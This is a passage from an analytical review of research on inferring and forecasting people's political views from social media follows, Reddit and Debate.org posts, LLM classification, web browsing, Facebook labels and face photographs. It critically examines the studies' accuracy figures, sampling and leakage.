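Barberá's estimated positions for members of Congress correlated at about 0.95 with positions derived from their votes. Much of that comes from separating the two parties. The correlation was 0.55 among Republicans alone and 0.61 among Democrats alone, so the method is better at telling which side someone is on than how extreme their views are.

The best check for ordinary users compared their positions on the scale with their campaign donations. Matching names and places identified 2,707 Twitter users in donation records. Among these users, 90% of those on the right of the scale had given to Republicans, and 98% of those on the left had given to Democrats. The scale therefore put about 95% of donors on the expected side, while always guessing "Democrat" would have been right for about 64%. Donors are an easy group to classify because few people are more firmly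 attached to a party.

A second check used voter registration in Ohio, where the records went back to 2000. Users who had registered as Democrats at least five times more often than as Republicans stood well to the left of those who leaned Republican. Because the check uses past registrations, it does not test forecasting, though the result fits the evidence that few people switch party.

Results were more uneven outside the United States. In five European countries, the estimates mostly put parties in the same order as experts do, but the British Liberal Democrats almost overlapped with the Conservatives, and the Dutch far right appeared more centrist than experts rate it. A single scale may be too simple for countries where economic and cultural questions divide voters differently.

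A politician's followers can also change while the politician's views stay the same. Later researchers recomputed positions using a faster version of the method and follower data from 2022. Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton were each placed roughly half as far from the center as with 2015 data, probably because more people who disagreed with them had started following them. Anyone using follower networks to track a person's politics over several years could easily mistake this kind of shift for a change in the person's views.

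### Text

Older methods learned surprisingly little about people's politics from what they wrote, though text seems like the most direct evidence. Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, studied about 91,000 users of Reddit, a large discussion site divided into thousands of topic forums. The users came from a forum for jokes about rival ideologies, where people label their own posts with their result on the Political Compass, an online quiz with separate economic and social scales.

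The researchers counted how often each person posted in other forums. Using activity in non-political forums alone, models identified users' economic position with up to 90.63% accuracy and their social position with up to 83%, depending on the model. The words in up to 100 of each person's comments were less predictive, at least with the methods available, which had to learn the political meaning of words from the training examples. Adding the words to the activity counts improved accuracy only slightly.

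Large language models have already learned many associations between parties and particular words and opinions, so they can classify a text politically without being shown examples first. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and a much smaller model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B, on two groups. The first was 3,511 users of Debate.org, a debating site, who had named the Republicans or the Democrats as their party on their profiles. The second was about 2,000 Reddit users.

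The procedure had two steps. GPT-4o first read one text at a time and answered "Republican" or "Democratic", with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. On Debate.org a text was everything a person had argued in one debate. On Reddit it was all of a person's comments in one forum, joined together, because most single comments are only a few words long. The ratings were informative. On texts that GPT-4o rated 1, its F1 score was around 0.5, which is what random guessing gives here, and on texts rated 5 it was above 0.8. (These F1 scores are averages over the two parties.)

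The second step combined the judgments into one answer per person. Lee and colleagues tried a simple majority vote, a majority vote among only the texts with the highest confidence, and a weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_t c_t\, p_t}{\sum_t c_t}$$

where $p_t$ is 1 if the model judged text $t$ Republican and 0 if Democratic, and $c_t$ is its confidence. A score above 0.5 means Republican. Say GPT-4o reads five texts by one person, calls three of them Democratic with confidence 1 and two Republican with confidence 5. The simple majority gives "Democratic". The weighted average is 10/13, or 0.77, which gives "Republican", and so does the vote among the most confident judgments. That vote did best in most of the tests, even though on Debate.org it used only about 30% of each person's texts.

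| GPT-4o's F1 score | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Single non-political texts | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| Non-political texts, combined per person | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Political texts, combined per person | 0.750 | 0.829 |
| Non-political texts after stricter filtering, combined per person | 0.670 | 0.722 |

The second row is striking, especially for Reddit, where people's non-political comments predicted their party almost as well as their political ones. But the division between the two was loose, because the researchers classified whole debate categories and forums rather than individual texts, and the Reddit forums they counted as non-political included Anarcho_Capitalism and MarchAgainstNazis. After they trained a separate classifier to remove political-looking text, the Reddit score fell from 0.799 to 0.722 (last row), though the size of the drop is only approximate because the two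 figures come from different sets of users.

The supplement also contains lower scores for non-political text, 0.649 on Debate.org and 0.689 on Reddit. These come from a comparison with conventional classifiers, in which the researchers split the data into five parts and scored each separately. The single-text scores did not change, but the combined scores fell, probably because each part contained fewer texts per person and the method relies on combining many weak clues. The amount a person has written may matter as much as how well the model classifies each text.

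The advantage of language models looks modest in that comparison. On single non-political texts from Debate.org, the best conventional classifier scored 0.612 and GPT-4o 0.619. GPT-4o pulled ahead when the researchers used its confidence ratings to combine texts. They combined the conventional classifiers' answers only by simple majority, saying that these classifiers produce no confidence scores. But some of them, including logistic regression, produce probabilities that could have been used in the same way.

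#### Which topics give people away

On Debate.org, users' arguments about religion predicted their political views (F1 score 0.742) nearly as well as their arguments about politics did. Arguments about science and health scored just under 0.7, and those about sports, music, fashion and films were less predictive. Topics were more predictive when their language resembled political language and when the same people also discussed politics.

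GPT-4o was more confident, and more often right, when a text contained words such as "tax" or "abortion", or "Tesla" in a forum about cars. Democrats and Republicans used some of the most informative words about equally often, so the model must have been using what people said about those topics, not just whether they mentioned them.

#### Why the Reddit test was easier

Reddit profiles don't list a user's party, so Lee and colleagues chose users from two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They sampled 1,000 people from each forum whose comments there had, on average, received more upvotes than downvotes. They tested the model only on what these people had written outside the two forums. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the forums and guessed the writers' party, and they were right 85% of the time on average.

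This selection makes the task easier in two ways. These people care enough about politics to post in a party's forum, and their comments come from the run-up to the 2024 presidential election, so their politics probably shows in what they write elsewhere. The sample also excludes people who support neither party. If 40% of the population supports neither, a model that is right about 80% of partisans but must assign everyone to one of the two parties would classify only 48% of the population correctly.

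The Debate.org users were less extreme cases, but they too had chosen to announce their party, on a site for people who like to debate. Another possible problem with both tests is that OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the model relied on patterns unrelated to the texts it was given.

#### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have come out since. Language models are very good at classifying openly political statements. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B distinguished left-wing from right-wing statements with 98% accuracy on a set of paired examples and 84.5% accuracy on statements from a Pew survey of Harris and Trump supporters. Inferring a person's politics is harder because most of what people write takes no political position.

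Inferring a person's politics is harder still when the person has written nothing. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) gave Google's Gemini models the advertisements that Australian users had seen online. From a user's whole ad history, the model identified the preferred party 41.6% of the time. This was well above the study's baselines, so the ads contain a political signal, but the model was wrong about most people. In a separate comparison with human judges, the model scored 32% and the humans 25%.

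Newer models aren't always better. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that when models looked up people's profiles on X, OpenAI's o3 inferred political orientation less accurately than the older GPT-4o. On Debate.org and Reddit, GPT-4o and the far smaller Llama model did well and badly on largely the same topics, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.84 between their scores, which suggests one limit on progress. Stronger models will probably get more out of the same text, but no model can infer a party preference from text that contains no trace of one.

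### Whose politics the studies inferred

All of these studies started with many more people than they could use.

| Data | Starting pool | People with known politics | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes, US | 58,466 volunteers | 9,752 | Facebook profile |
| Likes of politicians' posts, Denmark | 3,050 people surveyed | 659 | Intended vote |
| Twitter follows, US | 32.9 million followers of political accounts | 2,707 | Campaign donations |
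| Debate.org posts | 42,906 debaters | 3,511 | Debate.org profile |
| Reddit posts | About 24,500 commenters in two partisan forums | 1,992 | Approval from other members |

Some of the shrinkage is harmless. Many of the 32.9 million Twitter followers were inactive, automated or abroad, and the Reddit researchers drew a random sample after their filter. But Barberá also dropped anyone who followed fewer than three political accounts or had rarely tweeted about the 2012 candidates. He estimated positions for fewer than 1% of the followers, before matching any of them to donations.

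In Flanders the researchers first approached a panel of about 4,500 people, and only 524 agreed to share their likes. Nearly all the other participants came through newspaper websites and shared their likes in return for seeing what an algorithm would guess about them. They were more interested in politics than the general population.

An advertiser or a government would mainly want to infer the politics of people who don't state them publicly, and these studies have no labels for those people. A model may do worse on them, because people who don't talk about politics probably leave fewer clues.

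The labels also describe people's politics at about the time the researchers collected the data, or earlier. Turning some of these studies into forecasts would not be very difficult. The Flemish researchers stored the date of every like, so they could have used only the likes from before, say, 2015 to estimate the positions people reported in 2018, but their published models used all the likes.

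## Replications and tests on ordinary internet users

Direct replications of political inference, which repeat the original procedure on new people of the same kind, are rare, so most of the evidence comes from applying similar methods to a different country, website, population or type of data. Accuracy in these tests usually falls when the people are not openly political. If a direct replication fails, the original result was probably wrong or due to luck, but a failure in another setting may only mean that the result applies more narrowly than it seemed.

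### Ordinary Twitter users

By the early 2010s, several teams had reported inferring Twitter users' politics with over 90% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, suspected that these results depended on unusually political users. To test this, they built three groups of Americans: 397 governors and members of Congress; 1,837 "active" users who named their party or ideology in their profiles; and 262 "modest" users, who did not state their politics but sometimes tweeted about political topics.

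The modest users were hard to label by party. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 random accounts and collected up to ten tweets per person containing hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally often. Five paid online workers read each person's tweets and guessed the party. The researchers kept only people for whom at least three workers agreed, which left about 3% of the original accounts.

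Cohen and Ruths then trained and tested the same type of model within each group. It was 91% accurate for politicians, 84% for active users and 68% for modest users (their abstract gives 65%). Always guessing the larger party would have been right for 51%, 53% and 60% of these groups, respectively, so the model's advantage over that guess fell from 40 percentage points for politicians to 8 for modest users. One reason is that modest users talked about similar things whichever party they supported. The topics associated with Republicans and Democrats overlapped by 61% among modest users, compared with 37% among politicians.

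The 68% figure could be too low or too high. Workers who saw only ten tweets must have mislabeled some people, which lowers the model's apparent accuracy. But the group includes only people whose party at least three workers agreed on after reading their tweets, and the other 97% of accounts would presumably have been harder to classify.

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, avoided the labeling problem by asking people their ideology. They paid 3,938 American Twitter users to take a survey that included a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, and downloaded 4.8 million of their tweets. They left out the 399 people who answered "apathetic" or "other". For comparison with earlier work, they also gathered a set of 13,651 users who followed four well-known politicians from one side and none of the four chosen from the other. For each comparison,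 they used a logistic regression based on how often people wrote each of 234 political words.

| Groups the model had to tell apart | AUC | Approximate accuracy in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of liberal or conservative politicians | 0.97 | 91% |
| Very liberal and very conservative | 0.79 | 71% |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.68 | 63% |
| Moderately liberal and moderately conservative | 0.59 | 56% |

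The last column assumes bell-curved scores with equal spread. Every row uses the same type of model and list of words, so the fall from 91% to 56% is due to differences in the people tested. The politicians' followers used political words more than three times as often as even the very liberal and very conservative people in the survey. The researchers also used clusters of related words to predict where people fell on the full seven-point scale. Their best model was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

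A model's loss of accuracy on ordinary users could mean that they express their politics differently from activists, or just less often. Cohen and Ruths favored the first explanation. When they trained a model on one group and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 54% to 72%. Their introduction reports 11% accuracy for a model trained on politicians and tested on politically modest users, but this conflicts with their results table. Such a low figure would also be odd, since reversing the model's answers would make them 89% accurate.

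The survey supports the second explanation, at least for political words. A model trained only on the politicians' followers told very liberal from very conservative people with an AUC of 0.77, nearly as good as the model trained on those two groups. For moderates, it did slightly better than the model trained on moderates (0.63 against 0.59). Political words seem to mean much the same thing whoever writes them, but ordinary users write few of them. Models that used clusters of all kinds of words transferred less well.

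### Browsing histories

Web browsing might reveal more than tweets, because people visit websites without an audience. Bach and colleagues tested this with the browsing records of 1,991 Germans tracked for four months around the 2017 election. Their voting models were all less accurate than always guessing the most common outcome, and they also had low AUCs.

| Outcome | AUC, tracking data alone | AUC, survey demographics alone |
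|---|---|---|
| Undecided before the election | 0.607 | 0.608 |
| Voted | 0.605 | 0.667 |
| Voted for the AfD | 0.581 | 0.575 |
| Voted for the Greens | 0.691 | 0.676 |

The same records gave an AUC of 0.87 for whether someone was under 25 and 0.86 for whether someone was male. The tracking could therefore pick up strong patterns, but party choice did not leave one. Four months of browsing predicted a person's vote about as well as age, education, income, region and similar facts.

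Even these modest figures are imprecise. Bach and colleagues' recall figures imply that their test set contained only 49 AfD voters and 36 Green voters. With so few, each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the AfD result may be no better than chance. Their most encouraging finding, that adding websites and apps to demographics raised the AUC for AfD voting from 0.575 to 0.659, is also uncertain. Adding all the tracking data raised it to only 0.624, which suggests that some of the larger gain was luck.

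Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, studied attitudes instead of votes. They had records of 19 million website visits by 1,003 people in Germany between March and June 2019, and those people's answers to 15 questions on subjects such as immigration, climate change, populism and trust in parliament. They kept the roughly 1.6 million visits that lasted at least a minute, sorted the websites into categories such as shopping, travel and news, and counted each person's visits to each category.

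Their best result was for interest in politics, with a correlation of 0.15 between estimates and answers, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. The correlation for support for a democratic political system was 0.13, but that result disappeared when they repeated the cross-validation more times. R², which compares a model's squared error with that of guessing the average answer for everybody, was small and often negative. A negative R² means that the average answer was the better guess. Their models did better on age and gender.

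The categories probably explain part of this. The news sites *Bild*, *Welt* and *Focus* all fell under "news and media", so the models' input showed how much news someone read but not which outlets they preferred. That is a reasonable clue to someone's interest in politics but a poor one to their opinions on immigration.

### Browsing and the 2016 US election

Comarela, Durairajan and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Candidate Preference through Web Browsing History*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They had the browsing records of more than 100,000 Americans for the eight weeks before the 2016 presidential election, but did not know whom any of them supported, so they trained their model on state polls.

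The researchers began by labeling everyone in a state as a supporter of the candidate who led the polls there. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart by the websites they visited. They ranked the people in each state by the model's score and relabeled them to match the polls. If Hillary Clinton had 55% in a state, the 55% with the highest scores became Clinton supporters. They retrained the model on the new labels and repeated the process until the labels stopped changing. Finally, they set a separate cut-off for each state so that the share of Clinton supporters matched its polls from 10 September.

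The model used browsing from the last four days of the data, 31 October to 3 November, to estimate Clinton's share in each state, and its estimates correlated at 0.94 with the election results. It picked the wrong winner in three states, while the polls on the eve of the election were wrong in five. The polls had smaller errors on average, but the model picked more winners correctly, mainly because its errors favoured Clinton less.

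These figures don't measure how often the model was right about a person. Comarela and colleagues say they could not calculate accuracy, precision or recall because they had no individual labels. The correlation of 0.94 is also weaker evidence for browsing data than it looks, because a model that gave every person a random score would still reproduce September's polls if it had a separate cut-off for each state. Those polls already showed that California was more Democratic than Wyoming. Without the state cut-offs, the correlation was 0.80, and adding them raised it to 0.91.

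The evidence on change over time is more interesting because September's polls could not have supplied it. The model showed support for Clinton starting to fall around 25 October, three days before the FBI's director, James Comey, announced a review of new evidence about her handling of classified information. A later review of the polls found similar timing. Browsing data may therefore track shifts in a whole electorate, but people may also have changed what they read that week without changing whom they supported.

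### The labels Facebook assigns

A company with far more data than academic researchers might predict political views more accurately. In 2018, Facebook showed users a page listing the interests and traits it had assigned to them for advertisers, sometimes including a political label. For the Pew Research Center report *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, Hitlin and Rainie (2019) asked a representative sample of 963 American users to look at their own pages. Facebook had given 51% of them a political label, and 73% of those users called it very or somewhat accurate.

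Self-described moderates rejected their assigned label most often, at 36%, compared with 25% of conservatives and 20% of liberals. This fits the Twitter results, where people near the center were also the hardest to classify.

Bach and colleagues compare the 73% with their own results and suggest that more data and money may not help much. The comparison is weak, because Pew measured whether users accepted Facebook's label, and a mild liberal might call "moderate" somewhat accurate. Facebook also drew on information that users had given it, so some labels may repeat what people had told the company. Another 49% of users had no political label. If Facebook left out the people it was unsure about, labeling everyone would have lowered its success rate.

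### Why the results differ

Most of the disappointing browsing results come from Germany, while the best-known successes come from the United States. Country alone doesn't explain the gap, since the ordinary Twitter users who were so hard to classify were American. Having many parties makes the task harder, because a model must separate AfD voters from a mixture of everyone else. But in the Danish study of Facebook likes, a model identified people's party out of nine in 61% of cases, so having many parties doesn't make the task impossible.

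Coarse inputs are a better explanation for the German results. Bach and colleagues recorded complete web addresses, but their models mostly used the time people spent on whole websites and apps, not which articles they read or what they searched for. The models were also trained on only about 1,500 people. The researchers suggest that article titles and search queries might help. In early trials, Comarela and colleagues found that full web addresses did not improve their estimates of state totals, but whether they would improve predictions for individuals is still unknown.

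The strongest evidence is that accuracy depends on who the users are and what their data reveal. In the Twitter survey, the same kind of model was excellent for the least moderate users and nearly useless for the most moderate. The Danish researchers had much more explicit data than the German ones, since liking a party's post is close to declaring support for it, while visiting a shopping site is not.

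Ideology seems to be about as hard to infer from ordinary people's tweets as personality is from Facebook data. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found an average correlation of about 0.34 between personality scores and estimates based on Facebook data, or roughly 12% of the variation between people. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues combined all their word-based measures, their estimates of people's ideology, from liberal to conservative, had a correlation of 0.37 with the survey answers, and that was after leaving out people at the exact midpoint.

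### Faces

Photographs have produced some of the most contested results. Michal Kosinski, who led the 2013 study of likes, also wrote *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, which used photographs of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating website in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. An existing face-recognition program turned each face into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression learned which numbers went with being liberal or conservative.

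The 72% reported for American dating-site users is an AUC, and the figure was similar in the other samples. The model trained on American dating-site users also worked well on other samples, with an AUC of 0.68 for Canadian users, 0.67 for British ones and 0.71 for Facebook users. Older people, men and white people are more often conservative in the United States, so Kosinski also compared only pairs of people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. The AUC fell by about 0.035 on average, to between 0.65 and 0.71.

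The sample made the task easier, though. Kosinski excluded about half of the dating site's users because they had described themselves as centrist, libertarian, green or "other", or had said that they did not know. Facebook users counted as liberal or conservative only if they gave consistent answers to three questions.

We can't tell from the model's success what it detected. People choose their profile pictures, and liberals and conservatives might differ more in their expressions, grooming or camera angles than in the shape of their faces. Kosinski measured some of these choices, and head position, expression, glasses and facial hair together gave an AUC of only 0.59 for the Facebook users, compared with 0.73 for the full model. Other choices, such as makeup and lighting, could account for some of the difference.

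Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, tried to remove those choices. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory under standard conditions, with neutral expressions and the same head position. After adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's estimates correlated at 0.22 with people's scores on a political scale. Human raters did almost as well, at 0.21.

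The correlation of 0.22 and the 72% figure are on different scales. If political scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60 for telling the more liberal half of people from the more conservative half, and about 0.66 for telling the most liberal quarter from the most conservative quarter. The 0.66 figure is the fairer comparison with 72%, because the dating-site test also left out about half of the users. On that basis, the controlled photographs were only slightly less predictive than the dating-site ones.

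However, 591 people is a small sample. When the researchers applied a model built from the laboratory photographs to pictures of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was only 0.13. Kosinski also acknowledged in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces* that much of the signal in profile pictures probably comes from self-presentation, such as choices of expression and head position.

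In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a separate team, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), tested the idea in Denmark. They collected official photographs of about 3,300 candidates in the 2017 local elections and labeled each candidate left or right according to party. They converted the photographs to black and white because Danish parties use red and blue, and a red tie could have revealed a candidate's side. Their model was 61% accurate for both men and women, compared with 50% for random guessing. Under the usual assumptions, 61% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65, close to the laboratory result.

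They also produced heat maps showing which parts of each picture influenced the model. For men, the model relied partly on shirt collars, which remained visible after the standard cropping. Accuracy for men was 65% with the collars visible and 61% with a tighter crop, but the size of this difference is uncertain because the test set had only about 490 photographs of men and women combined. On photographs of members of the Danish parliament, the same model was 61% accurate for women and 57% for men.

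Rasmussen and colleagues found that the model tended to classify smiling candidates as right-wing, along with women whom a separate program rated as attractive, though both links were weak. Candidates choose their campaign photographs, so these results don't show whether the model was responding to the shape of a face or to the way a person presents it.

The dispute matters for forecasting because a model that relies on stable facial features would give the same estimate from photographs taken before and after someone changes party. A model that relies on self-presentation could in principle detect the change, but none of these studies included photographs of the same people before and after they changed party.

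### How leakage inflates results

Some published figures are too high because of leakage, the testing mistake described earlier. Political inference is especially prone to one form of it, in which researchers use the same behavior to label people and to classify them. Because of this risk, Cohen and Ruths selected their modest users only by hashtags that both parties used. If they had selected people who used strongly partisan hashtags, the workers would have based their labels on those hashtags, and the model would have found the same hashtags in the same tweets. The model would have looked accurate while learning little about people who don't use them.

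Leakage can also occur when researchers choose a model's inputs. Suppose a study has 12,000 inputs, none of which has any real connection to how people vote. About 600 will still pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. If a researcher picks those 600 using everyone's votes and only then splits people into training and test sets, the lucky patterns will appear in the test set too, because the votes of people in the test set helped select them. The model will seem to predict the votes of people it has never seen but will fail on anyone new. Bach and colleagues avoided this by discarding rarely used websites and apps without looking at how anyone had voted.

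A third route is for the same person to appear in both the training and test sets, for instance in two different photographs. The model can then recognize the person and repeat the label. Kosinski used one picture per person.

The shirt collars are a different problem, because a model could use a collar in real life just as it did in the test. The 65% was correct for photographs of men in shirts, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a figure for faces. Leakage is also unlikely to explain the gap between politicians and ordinary Twitter users, because Cohen and Ruths tested both groups in the same way.

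### Why exact replication is rare

Cohen and Ruths tried to get the data behind earlier Twitter studies, but could obtain only one dataset, reduced to word counts, because of Twitter's and universities' rules on data sharing. Their model was 87% accurate on it, compared with the 95% reported by the team that created it, which had used more information about each account. This partly confirms the earlier result, but only for the same politically active users.

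Social media data has since become harder for researchers to get. The 2013 study of likes used data from myPersonality, a Facebook quiz app whose users could donate their profile information to research. Its creators shared the data with other academics for years but stopped in 2018. That year, Facebook restricted what outside apps could collect, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have used data taken from millions of profiles. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023.

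Other datasets have always been closed to most researchers. The browsing records from the 2016 US election belong to comScore, a commercial audience-measurement company. Researchers who want to use the German records from 2017 must travel to the University of Mannheim. Kosinski does not name the dating website that supplied most of the photographs, so other teams cannot collect a new sample from it. The Danish candidates' photographs are easier to obtain because Denmark's public broadcaster published them on its website.

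## Forecasting later views from old posts

Several teams have tested whether people's posts reveal their later views by working backwards, which avoids collecting posts today and waiting years for the outcome. They find people whose position on some question is clear now, download what the same people posted earlier, and train a model on the earlier posts alone. If the model can separate a cause's later supporters from its later opponents, the earlier posts must contain some sign of which side each person would take.

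Studies that work backwards from known views can overstate accuracy because they include only people who later took a clear side. A forecaster in 2012 could not have known who those people would be, and would have had to include everyone who was posting, even those who later lost interest, closed their accounts or had no opinion. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 users eventually take a side on a new issue, and that a model trained to choose between "for" and "against" is right about 900 of them. The study would report 90% accuracy. Anyone using the model in advance would have to run it on all 10,000 users, and it would be right about only 900, or 9%. Researchers can avoid this problem by registering a forecast before a new survey wave, but they have to wait for the wave.

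It can also be unclear how much forecasting such a test involves, because people may already have held the view when they wrote the earlier posts. If their earlier answer to the same question is on record, comparing the model with the no-change baseline shows how much the model adds. But three of these tests concern something new at the time (a militant group, a terrorist attack and a presidential candidate), so few people had an earlier position. For these tests, the fairest comparison would be a guess from each person's general politics, for example that conservatives will back the next Republican candidate. None of the three studies reported such a comparison.

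### Support for ISIS

Magdy, Darwish and Weber (2015), in *#FailedRevolutions*, collected 3.1 million Arabic tweets from October to December 2014 that mentioned the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS), the militant group that seized large parts of both countries that year. They identified supporters by what people called the group, since supporters tend to write the full name, "Islamic State", while opponents prefer the Arabic acronym, Daesh. When a native speaker read samples of both kinds, 93% of the tweets with the full name supported the group, and 77% of those with the acronym opposed it.

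The researchers kept only people who had mentioned the group in at least ten tweets and had used the same kind of name at least 70% of the time, which left 11,332 supporters and 45,628 opponents. The native speaker checked 50 people from each group and found all 100 labels correct, though the true error rate in each group could be as high as about 6%.

The model used only the tweets each person posted before their first one for or against ISIS. This excluded 4,307 supporters (38%) whose accounts had backed ISIS from the start. Magdy and colleagues report that 7,225 supporters remained, although subtracting gives 7,025, a difference too small to matter. They added an equal number of opponents and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that assigns a weight to each word, hashtag and username and adds up the weights. In ten-fold cross-validation it was about 87% accurate, identifying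 84% of the later supporters and 90% of the later opponents.

The hashtags that the model weighted most heavily for later supporters were about the Arab Spring uprisings, protests in Saudi Arabia and Mohamed Morsi, the Egyptian president whom the army removed in 2013. Only three of the top 50 were about religion. The top hashtags for later opponents were about Instagram, baklava and an exhibition in Abu Dhabi, or praised the governments of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. The model may therefore mostly have separated people who were angry with Arab governments from people who were not. Many people angry with those governments never supported ISIS, and the test includes them only if they later wrote at least ten tweets about the group.

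Some signs also changed their meaning. Before people took sides on ISIS, a hashtag naming the al-Nusra Front, another Islamist rebel group in Syria, was a sign of later support for ISIS. In a separate model trained on tweets from after people had taken sides, the group's name was the second-strongest sign of opposition, which the researchers attributed to ISIS attacks on rival rebels. A forecaster in 2013 could not have known that the two groups' supporters would end up on opposite sides.

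The gap between the posts and the outcome varied from person to person. The last tweet the model used could date from the day before someone's first tweet about ISIS, and that person might have supported the group for months without mentioning it. The researchers also couldn't download about 15,000 of the 180,000 accounts they had identified, because the owners had deleted them or made them private, or Twitter had suspended them. Twitter was removing ISIS accounts at the time, so the missing people probably included some of the most open supporters. The 87% figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and the same model would raise far more false alarms where supporters are rare.

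### Attitudes to Muslims after the Paris attacks

On 13 November 2015, ISIS attackers killed about 130 people in Paris. Many Twitter users blamed Muslims in general, and many more defended them. In *#ISISisNotIslam or #DeportAllMuslims?*, Magdy, Darwish and colleagues (2016) tested whether Americans' earlier Twitter activity could predict whether they would blame or defend Muslims.

The team collected 8.36 million tweets over about 50 hours, starting seven hours after the attacks. Online workers labeled a sample of 1,534 English tweets about Islam as defending Muslims, attacking them or neutral. The researchers then copied each label to every tweet with the same text, most of them retweets. This left 44,257 labeled American users, 77% of whom had defended Muslims. The model's inputs were each user's profile, the text of their earlier tweets, and their "network" (the accounts they had retweeted,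 mentioned or replied to).

The hardest test is predicting the views of the 33,576 users who had not used the words "Islam" or "Muslim" in their earlier tweets. A majority baseline, which guesses that every user would defend Muslims, was right for 82% of them, and the model based on networks was right for 88%. Of the users the model flagged as hostile, 79% were, but it found only 51% of the hostile users. Its F1 score, averaged over the two groups, was 0.77 in the paper's results table but 0.82 in the abstract. The table also lists an F1 of 0.61 for the baseline, but the baseline's scores for the two groups, 0.90 and 0, average 0.45. The model's lead in F1 was therefore larger than the paper reports.

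Darwish, Magdy and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Online Islamophobic Behavior after #ParisAttacks*, extended the study to Britain and France.

| | Best AUC, users who had mentioned Islam | Best AUC, users who had not | Majority baseline for users who had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.90 | 0.82 | 82% |
| United Kingdom | 0.82 | 0.71 | 88% |
| France | 0.70 | 0.65 | 85% |

AUC is the safer measure here, because some of the accuracy figures for Britain and France are impossible. For example, one French model correctly identified 62% of the users who defended Muslims and 54% of those who attacked them. Its accuracy must lie between those two numbers, but the table lists it as 87%.

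The method worked much less well outside the United States. Darwish and colleagues suggest that the French model had less data to learn from and that the French discussed the attacks in more detail because they happened in France. Another possible reason is that American attitudes to Muslims were more closely tied to party. The Americans who turned hostile had earlier retweeted or mentioned Fox News, Donald Trump and Ted Cruz, while those who defended Muslims had favored Bernie Sanders, Barack Obama and liberal news outlets. A model that only identified Republicans would therefore have predicted many of these attitudes.

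That makes the study closer to inference than to forecasting. The researchers explicitly assumed that each person's attitude stayed the same before and after the attacks. On that assumption, the attacks prompted people to state a view they already held, and the model estimated that view before they stated it. The researchers could have tested the assumption by labeling the old tweets of the 10,681 Americans who had mentioned Islam before the attacks and checking how many kept the same position. That would also have given them a no-change baseline.

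The labels make the task easier in another way. Two of the five most retweeted hostile tweets were Trump's and another was Cruz's. Anyone who retweeted one of these tweets counted as hostile, and earlier retweets or mentions of Trump and Cruz were among the strongest signs of hostility. Some of the model's success must come from people's tendency to keep retweeting Trump.

#### Networks against text

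In the American results, the accounts people interacted with were more informative than what they wrote. Aldayel and Magdy collected seven such comparisons from different studies and datasets, and network data scored higher than text in six. The gap ranged from 2 points on a standard collection of labeled tweets to 21 points on debates about gun control, abortion and health care.

This finding has two limitations. When the Paris researchers removed every tweet that mentioned Islam from the histories of users who had discussed it, the performance of the network data alone fell by about 40%, while the performance of the text hardly changed. Much of the network data's performance therefore came from the accounts people had interacted with while discussing Islam. The text models in these comparisons also mostly used word counts or similar older methods, and large language models might narrow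 the gap.

### Trump supporters, four years earlier

*Roots of Trumpism* (Massachs, Monti and colleagues, 2020) covered a much longer gap, using Reddit activity from 2012 to forecast who would take part in r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, in 2016. The forum opened in 2015, so nobody could have been a member in 2012.

The study covered 44,924 people who had written at least ten comments in each of 2012 and 2016 in r/politics or any of the 50 forums with the most similar users. Someone counted as a Trump supporter if they had written at least four more comments in r/The_Donald than in the forum for Hillary Clinton, and their r/The_Donald comments had a combined score (upvotes minus downvotes) at least four points higher. This group included 7,083 people, or 15.8%.

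| Data from 2012 | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forums the person commented in | 0.68 | 34.8% |
| Scores the person's comments received | 0.67 | 33.7% |
| Replies to members of political forums | 0.55 | 26.7% |
| Forums and scores together | 0.70 | 35.3% |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 15.2% |
| Flagging everyone as a supporter | 0.50 | 27.2% |

The last row is calculated from the share of supporters and does not appear in the paper, which compares its best F1 score of 35.3% only with random guessing. Flagging everyone as a supporter would find all the supporters with a precision of 15.8%, which gives an F1 of about 27%. The best model beats that by eight points, but the models based on replies or on words in people's post titles (25.9%) don't beat it.

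The best model flagged about a third of all the users. It found 56% of the supporters (its recall), but only 27% of the people it flagged were supporters (its precision). These figures imply an accuracy of about 69%, against 84% for always guessing "not a supporter". Still, a person the model flagged was 1.7 times as likely to be a supporter as a person picked at random, which is a respectable result for a forecast based on four-year-old comments about other subjects.

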